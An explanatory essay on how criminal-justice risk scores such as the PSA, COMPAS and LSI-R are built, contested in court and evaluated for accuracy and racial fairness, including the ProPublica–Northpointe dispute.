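# Published scoring formulas and accountability in AI-assisted decisions: the evidence from criminal-justice risk tools

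## What is a scoring formula, and where do judgments enter it?

A scoring formula is a rule that assigns points to facts about a case and adds them up. Similar fixed public rules are common. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) mentions Canada's permanent residency program, food assistance in the United States and the score that guides liver transplants. American criminal courts use scoring formulas to predict whether a person will miss a court date, get arrested again or incur a new conviction. These formulas are called risk assessment tools. Judges and parole boards look at the scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentences or parole.

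Some of these formulas are published in full, including how many points each fact is worth. But a clerk, an interviewer or, more recently, an AI model first has to decide whether a hearing counts as missed or an offense counts as violent, and outsiders seldom see how those judgments are made. It is therefore an open question whether publishing a formula lets people check and contest the resulting decisions or mainly makes the judgments behind it look objective. Criminal justice is a good place to study this because courts have used scores for about three decades, giving researchers and defense lawyers time to scrutinize them.

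### How to build a points formula

The designer starts from old cases and picks an outcome that the records show, such as a missed court date. Then comes a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact about a person raises or lowers the chance of that outcome when the other facts stay the same. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form:

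log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of the outcome, each x is an input (one fact or rating that the formula counts), and each b is a coefficient, the size of that input's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coefficients are 0.4 for a pending charge, 0.5 for a past conviction and 0.9 for a recently missed hearing. To make the score easy to add up by hand, the designer divides all three by 0.4, which gives 1, 1.25 and 2.25, and rounds the results to 1, 1 and 2. These whole numbers are the weights. A past conviction was a slightly stronger sign than a pending charge, but after rounding the two count the same. The designer next sets cut-offs, the scores at which a case moves from one risk category to the next. Finally, somebody attaches a recommended action to each category, which is separate from the prediction.

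The main example here is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013 for decisions about pretrial release. Its researchers worked from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025). They kept the nine inputs that predicted best. Questions that required an interview did not improve the predictions, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on such tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) think that the weights came from a logistic regression, but that the designers rounded the odds ratios (e raised to the power b) instead of the coefficients (b). If so, the PSA's totals would track the underlying regression only loosely, because coefficients add up whereas odds ratios multiply.

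These methods are classical statistics, not machine learning, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most tools now in use appear to rest on methods of this kind. The one exception they could identify is a tool at Pennsylvania's parole board that used a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees. Researchers test whether a tool works with a validation study, which compares its scores with what people later did. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

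### One defendant and nine inputs

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a national initiative that helps courts use the PSA, publishes the tool's current official points table on its web page *How the PSA Works*. Its four-page printable sheet, *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), lists every weight and cut-off. The nine inputs produce three results: separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

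In an invented example, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one old misdemeanor conviction, and he missed one court date last year. A dash means the input does not count toward that result.

| Input | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense violent | No | – | – | 0 |
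| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court dates, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

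The PSA produces scores but doesn't recommend an action, so early users added a local rule called the Decision-Making Framework. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomized trial from 2017 to 2019. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' simplified description, the Framework there recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise. It also recommended cash bail for anyone with a violence flag, an extradition or one of several serious violent charges. A person on a signature bond pays nothing to leave jail, while a person given cash bail must first deposit a set sum with the court (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*).

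The man's new-arrest score is 5, so the recommendation is cash bail. If the police had arrested him after his twenty-third birthday, he would not have received the two points for age. His total would have been 5 instead of 7, his score would have been 4 instead of 5, and the recommendation would have been release on his signature. Without either the missed hearing or the conviction, his total would be 6, which also gives a score of 4. Without the pending charge, his score would be 3. If a clerk overlooks any one of these three entries, the recommendation changes from cash bail to release.

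### Six places where someone exercises judgment

A decision that uses a scoring formula depends on choices about the outcome, the inputs, the weights, the cut-offs, the recommendation and the final ruling. Publishing the formula shows the weights and cut-offs in full, along with the outcome and the list of inputs. It does not show how anyone filled in the answers for those inputs, or the choices behind the recommendation and the final ruling.

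The outcome a formula predicts has to be something that courts or police record. The PSA's second score predicts arrest, including arrest by citation or summons, whether or not a conviction follows. Older documents call this "new criminal activity", which overstates what an arrest record shows, since an arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the person did. Likewise, a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar. The official sheet gives both definitions, so a critic can at least see which imperfect measures the designers accepted.

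Judgment enters the inputs through the answers to the questions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Readiness* explains that staff answer the nine questions and software calculates the scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court employees in Dane County looked up the facts in online records. Even deciding whether someone has a pending charge can require interpretation. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) spends three pages on that question and one on age. The national *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) had to clarify at what moment a charge counts as pending, and when the charge underlying the case counts. Multnomah County, Oregon, applied its own definition of a violent offense when it scored the violence flag. These rulings don't appear in the points table, which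 lists only "Yes, 1 point."

The weights are the most public part of the system, and a reader can check the arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether a weight is right for a given place. Severson and colleagues report that an earlier study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, found virtually no correlation between the PSA's age inputs and the outcomes they are meant to predict. In the invented case, age alone made the difference between cash bail and release.

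Some cut-offs follow from data. The PSA's developers put people with three and four failure-to-appear points in one category because they saw no discernible difference in how often the two groups missed court, according to *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson's (2026) validation study for Multnomah County. The cut-off for the violence flag is more doubtful. The official table raises the flag at four points, which is level 4 on a six-level scale. Development figures in a presentation on the North Carolina Courts website (2016) give a rate of new violent activity of 3.9% at level 3, 4.3% at level 4, 6.1% at level 5 and 11.1% at level 6. The rate barely rises from level 3 to level 4, so this is an odd place for the cut-off if the aim is to single out dangerous people. In the same figures, 7.2% of flagged defendants went on to new violent activity, against 2.4% of the rest, so about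 93 in 100 flagged people did not. Multnomah County leaves the flag out of its reports to judges for fear of misinforming them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call the choice of a cut-off normative. A lower cut-off flags more of the people who will reoffend but also more who will not, and a regression cannot determine how many correct flags justify each wrong one.

Recommendations are even further removed from the data. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that many different recommendations can fit the same predictions, and the PSA's history supports this. Arizona's 2015 framework (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, 2015) added the two scores together. Under it, the 22-year-old's total of 9 would have put him in the top band, with maximum conditions if released. At 23, his total of 8 would have put him in the strictest of three ordinary levels.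 The grid that the City of New Orleans used places him at risk level 4 at either age. In Multnomah County, the same scores only guide how closely officials monitor someone the judge has agreed to release.

The publisher has changed its view of what the scores are for. In 2018 it replaced the Decision-Making Framework with a Release Conditions Matrix, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* now tells courts to keep detention, cash bail and automatic increases for serious charges out of the matrix. It also advises against coloring the high-scoring boxes red. Local officials still choose the release level for every box, and the same organization's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges that at first they do so without knowing how people with those scores behave in their county. These choices are recorded in a separate local document, and Arizona's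 carried a notice that forbade copying or redistributing it.

A judge then makes the decision. The Dane County judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. Based on counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), this judge overrode the recommendation, meaning departed from it after seeing it, in 232 of 948 cases, or about a quarter. In 162 of those 232 cases, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation. The points table does not explain why the judge was more lenient in those cases and not in others.

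### COMPAS, the secret counterpart

Much of the public argument about risk scores concerns a different tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Equivant, a private company formerly called Northpointe. Its questionnaire covers family, friends, housing, work, drug use and attitudes as well as criminal record, and an assessor completes it from files and an interview. The output includes scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending and of violent reoffending. Equivant does not publish how it turns the answers into scores, but in *State v. Loomis* (2016) Wisconsin's highest court let a judge use the scores at sentencing.

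Researchers disagree about what kind of model COMPAS is. Albright describes it as a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. Their account seems more likely because it draws on work that tried to reproduce the scores, but the company's documentation is too limited for outsiders to be sure. A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is secret or because it is too complex. COMPAS is certainly opaque because it is secret, but it may not be complex.

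### What publication is supposed to achieve

Ben-Michael and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that policy-making needs transparency "to ensure accountability". Transparency and accountability are easy to confuse, and a third idea, auditability, belongs between them. Transparency means people can read the rule. Auditability means an outsider can reproduce a decision, test each step that led to it and get errors corrected. Accountability means an identifiable person or body must explain the decision, can face a challenge over it, and must correct it if it is wrong. The shoplifting defendant has transparency once his lawyer can read the points table. For an audit, he also needs the court record behind "one missed date", the local definition the clerk applied and someone with the power to correct the entry. Accountability would require someone to answer for the two points he got for being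 22, and for the county's view that a score of 5 calls for cash bail.

There is a serious case for published formulas. Judges without a tool differ widely in how they weigh a defendant's history, and Lovins and Magnuson note that people with similar records and charges get different terms of release within the same court system. A formula applies the same criteria to everyone and gives the defense something specific to challenge. A judge can hold a defendant's youth against him without leaving any record of it. Because the PSA publishes how much weight it gives to youth, a researcher in New Mexico can test that weight and report that it does not work there.

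Others suspect that the procedure disguises judgments by passing a contestable choice through a calculation, so that the choice looks neutral and nobody answers for it. The language used to describe the PSA gives this suspicion some support. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the Framework as combining "objective information from the PSA" with local policy and values, as though values came in only at the second stage. By then the designers have already chosen to count arrests and to raise a flag for violence at four points. If the 22-year-old asks who decided that he should pay to go home, the judge can point to the recommendation, the county to the scores and the foundation to 750,000 old cases. Albright suspects that judges do get some protection from blame this way.

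## What could defendants learn about a COMPAS score, and what could they challenge?

Eric Loomis brought the best-known legal challenge to COMPAS. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) set out the facts for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offenses, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he drove the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The court dismissed the other three as "read-in" charges, which the judge could still consider at sentencing.

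Before sentencing Loomis, the judge ordered a presentence investigation report, a background file on the defendant, which came with a COMPAS assessment attached. Bar charts put Loomis at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The assessment also listed 21 questions about his past with the answers, which recorded 12 arrests, at least five returns to custody while on parole, and four new charges or arrests while on probation. The report carried a warning that risk scores should not decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison.

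At the hearing the prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his history on supervision, and risk assessment tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis got a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision after release. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

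### How the court answered him

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check its secret formula for accuracy, the scores described groups rather than him, and COMPAS took his gender into account.

Precedent supported the complaint about secrecy. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a plurality of the US Supreme Court found that a judge had violated due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on information that the lawyers never saw. Wisconsin's courts later applied the same reasoning to presentence reports generally. Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, meaning commercial information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential. Loomis argued that disclosing a score without its weights also withheld information.

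Bradley called the comparison imperfect. Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. He could check the 21 answers and dispute the scores by pointing to other evidence about himself. He could also learn from Northpointe's handbook for practitioners that the scores rest largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors like substance abuse and criminal associates.

The court partly agreed with him about group data. COMPAS can identify groups that reoffend often, but not which of their members will reoffend. Wisconsin's own corrections department gives the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offense. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about one case in ten. Bradley wrote that a sentence determined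 by such a score would raise due process problems, but that a judge who weighs the score alongside other evidence is still sentencing an individual.

The complaint about gender failed even though the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said men and women got the same assessment and the software then compared each person with a group of the same gender. The court did not settle which account was right. It held that taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, which would have raised the question of whether the state may treat men and women differently even when the statistics are accurate.

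The court therefore upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores in future. Judges may consider a score when they divert low-risk people from prison, set conditions of probation, or assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

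These limits are difficult to apply. In finding that a defendant can't live safely under supervision, a judge usually also decides to send that person to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to draw the line more sharply in a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result). She wrote that a court may consider a score, which means observing it and weighing it with other factors, but may not rely on it, which means depending on it for the sentence. Her dictionary definitions are clear, but they are hard to apply to a sentencing transcript because judges may well use the same words whether they considered a score or relied on it.

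The ruling is easier to defend on the facts of this case. The judge could rely on Loomis's long criminal record and believed the state's account of the shooting. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Bradley pointed out that the alternative to a score had often been a judge's intuition, which is no easier to inspect. The weakest part of the court's argument is the judge's assurance that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The judge gave that assurance only after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can test it.

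### What the 21 answers could not tell him

Suppose Loomis had found that the list showed 12 arrests when he had only ten. He could have asked for a correction, but he could not have said whether it would lower his score by three points or leave it unchanged. The shoplifting defendant can work this out from the PSA's points table in a minute. Courts usually want to know whether an error mattered before they reopen a decision, and a defendant without the weights cannot show that it did. Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner who disputed one answer on his COMPAS questionnaire, had the same difficulty. Loomis also could not check the sum. If the software had misapplied Northpointe's formula, he could not have told from the bar charts.

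The weights would also have shown how much the score added to what the judge already knew. The judge said that COMPAS reinforced a conclusion he had drawn from Loomis's history and the nature of his offenses. But a score based largely on criminal history will tend to support the same conclusion as that history. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the Justice Department's lawyers Wall, Blanco and colleagues described the 21 answers as the basis for Loomis's general reoffending score. If that is correct, the judge counted much of the same record twice, once directly and once through the score. Bradley wrote only of "the extent" to which the assessment depended on those answers. Without the formula, neither Bradley nor the government's lawyers could be sure. If part of the score came from something else, such as age, a judge might have wanted to treat that part differently, because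 many people regard youth as a reason for leniency.

Loomis also needed data about the group COMPAS compared him with, which the weights would not have contained. That group was a national sample, and Wisconsin had not yet completed a validation study on its own population. David Thompson, a forensic psychologist who testified for Loomis, said the sentencing court didn't know whether the group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

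The secrecy also handicapped the judges. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy. The court refused without comment, over Abrahamson's dissent, but then cited the company's publications. She thought the refusal was a mistake, and she was probably right, although Northpointe considered its weights a trade secret and was unlikely to disclose them in a brief. Wall and colleagues at the Justice Department saw even less. Wisconsin law sealed the presentence report, so they had to rely on the state court's description of it.

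### Can a warning make up for missing weights?

The court's main remedy was a written warning. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now list the limits on its use and should also tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
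- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS uses a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update this list as new research appeared.

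These are all good reasons for doubt, but a judge can't tell from them what to do with a particular score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority defendants does not learn by how much, or whether it has overrated the person in the courtroom, and so doesn't know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or ignore it. The research before the Wisconsin Supreme Court was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study in California found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of accuracy and the violence scale did not. Bradley wrote in a footnote that the court was "not in a position to evaluate" the scientific reliability of such work, and a trial judge has less time to evaluate it and no better access to it.

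Abrahamson wanted to go further and make judges discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. This would give an appeals court something to review, but trial judges would have to assess a formula that neither they nor the lawyers had seen.

The report before the judge at Loomis's sentencing already included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison, yet the judge cited them when ruling out probation. One case can't show how judges in general respond, but it suggests that a warning may not stop a judge from using the scores this way.

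The warnings are still useful because defense lawyers can quote them and they may stop a judge from treating a score as a finding about the defendant. The duty to give independent reasons is probably more useful, since an appeals court can check whether the judge gave them. But once a judge has given enough other reasons, the sentence stands whether or not the score was right, so the defendant has little chance of getting anyone to examine the score. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, accused the court of failing to protect due process rights.

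Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and the Court asked the federal government for its views. The government's lawyers advised against hearing it. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), they thought risk assessments raised "novel constitutional questions" that might eventually deserve the Court's attention. They considered this a poor case for deciding those questions, partly because Wisconsin had approved only narrow uses and the judge would have imposed the same sentence anyway. The Court declined to hear the case on June 26, 2017, according to its docket. The refusal left open whether due process limits the use of secret algorithms in sentencing, as the same office noted in *SCOTUS denies Loomis petition* (2017), because declining to hear a case is not a ruling on the merits.

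### Indiana and Kansas: seeing how an officer filled in the form

Courts in other states have dealt with a different tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a commercial questionnaire that a probation officer or other assessor completes. In Indiana, Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The judge mentioned his high LSI-R score and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (Dickson, 2010), the state's highest court upheld the sentence because other evidence independently supported it. The Wisconsin court later used much the same reasoning.

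Malenchik's presentence report gave his total score, 41, and a more detailed breakdown. He objected that the questionnaire had no proven scientific reliability and that its scoring was not objective. Dickson's description of the LSI-R lends the second objection some support. The assessor has to judge a person's use of time, emotional state and attitudes, among other things. Many questions call for a choice between phrases such as "some room for improvement" and "need for improvement", and a defendant who sees the choice still doesn't know why the assessor made it.

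On the same day, the Indiana court ruled on the case of a man with two convictions for child molesting, who argued that the trial judge should have treated his relatively low LSI-R score as a reason for leniency (summarized in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State*, 2010). The court left his eight-year sentence in place, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*. Indiana judges may use a score to help decide how someone serves a sentence, but they may not treat it as a reason to lengthen or shorten the sentence.

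In Kansas the score had a larger legal role, and the defendant had more success in challenging it. John Keith Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the state's guidelines called for probation. The judge still had to decide who would supervise him. Kansas law reserves community corrections, one of two forms of supervision, for people who score as at least a moderate risk on the LSI-R. Walls scored high, so the judge assigned him to community corrections. Walls thought the rating was wrong because he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the questions, the answers and the points for each question, but received only a cover page with totals for broad areas. The judge reasoned that the disclosure law covered "diagnostic" reports, which only a medical provider could produce.

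In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence and ordered that Walls get the complete assessment. It found that the trial judge had misread the law and also violated due process by giving Walls no opportunity to challenge information the judge was required to use. Unlike Loomis's judge, Walls's judge could not describe the score as mere corroboration, because the placement would have been unlawful without it.

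In a tool that simply adds up points, anyone who sees an answer and the points it earned can see how much that answer counts. Walls therefore stood to learn much of what Loomis could not. But the court's order expressly excluded proprietary material, which Walls's lawyer had not requested. The decision is also unpublished, which weakens it as a precedent. A challenge to a score can also fail. In *State v. Stone*, a woman sentenced in Kansas in March 2021 contested her LSI-R result and her placement with community corrections, but the appeals court upheld the sentence.

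### New York: an expert gets the formula on paper

In New York, a lawsuit reached the COMPAS formula itself. In 2018, several people serving life sentences with the possibility of parole for crimes they committed before they were 18 sued the state's parole commissioners. New York's rules require the parole board to consider COMPAS scores and to give an individual reason if it departs from them to deny release. The plaintiffs argued that the commissioners were using the scores without knowing whether youth raised a person's score. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was 26, had a conviction from the age of 13 and scored high for felony violence. Documents that Northpointe had already handed over confirmed that age was an input but did not show how much it affected the score.

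In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to produce the regression models for two scales, general and violent reoffending, and its "norm group" data. The company uses these records of offenders from several places to build the models and to convert scores into the form that commissioners see. Only eight named lawyers were allowed to read the material, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could not understand it without an expert. They chose Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who had tried and failed to work out the formula from the outside. She had also said that "there should not be a business model" for COMPAS. Northpointe replied that giving her access would threaten its existence.

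In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the plaintiffs. Trade secrets have no absolute protection in American litigation, so a court weighs one side's need for the evidence against the other side's risk of commercial harm. The weight that COMPAS gives to youth was central to the plaintiffs' claims. Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had promised under oath to keep the material confidential, and McCarthy did not accept that a critic was as dangerous to the company as a rival. At the hearing, the plaintiffs also suggested that the material might not be a trade secret, because Northpointe had already published the inputs. McCarthy rejected that argument because they had raised it too late, and she never decided whether the material was a trade secret.

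The access came with tight conditions. McCarthy told the parties to draft an order under which Rudin would get the material on paper, could not copy, scan or manipulate it, and could not use it in any other project. Paper may be enough for examining a regression model, since a reader can look up the coefficient for age, but it is a poor way to examine a dataset. An expert has to run calculations to test whether the norm group suits people who committed their crimes as children, and these conditions seem to rule out most of those calculations. Nobody could file the material publicly, and the lawyers could not discuss it with their clients unless Northpointe or the court agreed, so Delima's lawyer might know why he had scored high but not be allowed to tell him.

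The lawsuit had not produced a ruling on COMPAS and youth by mid-2023. A judge ordered settlement talks in February of that year, and the case was in mediation in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Flores v. Stanford*. Other plaintiffs in New York have had less success getting access. In *Mrani v. New York State Department of Corrections and Community Supervision*, the judge privately reviewed a COMPAS assessment from prison intake, found it irrelevant to the case and refused to make the department produce it, according to the order on Justia.

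| Case | What the defense or plaintiffs could see | Who could see it | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Malenchik*, Indiana, 2010 | LSI-R total and breakdown | Defendant and judge | The assessor's reasons for subjective ratings |
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | 21 answers and three scores | Defendant and judge | Weights and comparison data |
| *Walls*, Kansas, 2017 | Questions, answers and points for each | Defendant and his lawyer | Proprietary material |
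| *Flores*, New York, 2021 | Regression models and comparison data | Named lawyers and one expert, under a protective order | Everything, for the plaintiffs themselves and the public |
| *Mrani*, New York | Nothing from the disputed document | The judge alone | The whole assessment |

### Which objections would a published formula have met?

If Northpointe had published the COMPAS formula, Loomis could have recalculated his scores and shown how much any wrong answer changed them. The formula would have settled the argument about how COMPAS treats gender, and the court could have focused on whether that treatment was lawful. The New York plaintiffs could have learned how much COMPAS adds for youth without three years of litigation, and their lawyers could have explained it to them.

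A published formula would have helped Walls much less, because he needed to know how an officer had filled in the form about him. It would also have done little for Malenchik, who complained that the scoring was subjective. Both men objected to the inputs, which can be explained only from the case file and by the assessor.

Publishing the formula would help indirectly with the missing Wisconsin study, because outsiders with access to court records could run local cases through it, much as researchers checked the PSA's age inputs in New Mexico. It would not address the complaint that scores describe groups, which also applies to the PSA's public points table. It also would not stop a judge from using a tool at sentencing that its maker designed for treatment and supervision.

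The New York case also shows that a score may explain little about a decision. Seven of the eight named plaintiffs had favorable COMPAS scores when the board denied them parole, so those seven needed the board's reasons more than the formula's weights.

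## Do secret formulas predict better than published ones?

Northpointe told the New York court that showing its formula to a critic would threaten the company's existence. Courts might reasonably accept a secret formula if it predicted much better than a public one, since better predictions would keep fewer harmless people in jail and let fewer dangerous ones out. COMPAS is the obvious tool to test because in 2016 journalists published thousands of its scores along with what those people did next, and researchers have been comparing it with simpler formulas ever since.

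### How to tell whether a score is any good

Most validation studies report the AUC, which is how often a tool gives a higher score to a person who reoffended than to one who didn't.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the secret COMPAS and the public PSA. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Where studies allowed a comparison by race, the review found that the tools generally predicted about equally well for each group, although they did notably worse for defendants of color in three comparisons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues of 11 tools used at sentencing, which found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. With smaller studies included, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, so at least one tool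 did worse than guessing in at least one sample.

These ranges can't show whether secret tools predict better than public ones, because the studies used different populations and follow-up periods. A fair comparison requires running both kinds of formula on the same people.

The AUC measures whether a tool ranks people in the right order, but not how likely any of them is to reoffend, which a judge needs to know. If a tool reported half of everyone's true risk, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but 40% of the people it rated at 20% would reoffend. A tool is well calibrated if its stated risks match what happens. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 instead of percentages, so researchers usually ask whether a given score means the same chance of reoffending for different groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

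A third set of measures depends on the cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had labeled high-risk. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it had labeled low-risk. The positive predictive value is the share of people labeled high-risk who did reoffend. The argument over race and COMPAS was about which of these measures should be equal across racial groups.

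### ProPublica, Northpointe and the same set of numbers

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the nonprofit news organization ProPublica, opens with two petty thefts in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old black woman with a juvenile record and a friend grabbed a child's bike and scooter. A 41-year-old white man who had served time for armed robbery shoplifted some tools. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 and him a 3. Over the next two years, she faced no new charges, while he went to prison for breaking into a warehouse.

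Two cases prove little, so the journalists used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched the pretrial cases with later court records. ProPublica's methods article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score from 5 to 10 as a prediction that the person would do so.

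| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **Positive predictive value** | **63%** | **59%** |

COMPAS gave a score of 5 or more to 805 of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest (45%) and to 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23%). It also gave low scores to nearly half of the white defendants who were later arrested, a mistake it made less often with black defendants. Critics thought 5 was too low a score to count as high-risk, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the gap in false positives widened to three to one.

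The AUC does not reflect any of this. If we count a pair with the same label as half right, the table gives an AUC of 0.64 for both groups. Using the full 1-to-10 scale, ProPublica found that COMPAS ordered about 66% of pairs correctly. Northpointe's own earlier study had reported 68%, slightly below the 70% the company described as satisfactory.

Northpointe replied that predictive values were the right thing to compare, and those are close. A black defendant with a high score was about as likely to be arrested again as a white defendant with one. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, tested calibration and also rejected the charge of bias. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed from the Broward data that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and had similar predictive values at the usual cut-offs.

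COMPAS was less well calibrated by sex. Of the women it rated high-risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two standards of fairness conflict whenever the groups have different base rates (the share of people who reoffend). In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in A and 300 in B will reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

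In group A, the tool flags 300 reoffenders. For 60% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In group B, it flags 180 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 17%. The tool could raise group B's rate to 40% by flagging 280 people who will not reoffend instead of 120. But then only 39% of its flags in group B would be correct, so "high-risk" would mean a different chance of reoffending in each group.

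In general,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

where p is the base rate and PPV the positive predictive value. If two groups have the same PPV but a different p, at least one of the error rates has to differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. The equation doesn't say that the gap had to be as large as it was, but some gap was unavoidable.

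Publishing the weights would not have removed the conflict, since it arises for any imperfect formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that even a formula using only age would have had a similar gap in error rates, because the black defendants in the data were younger on average.

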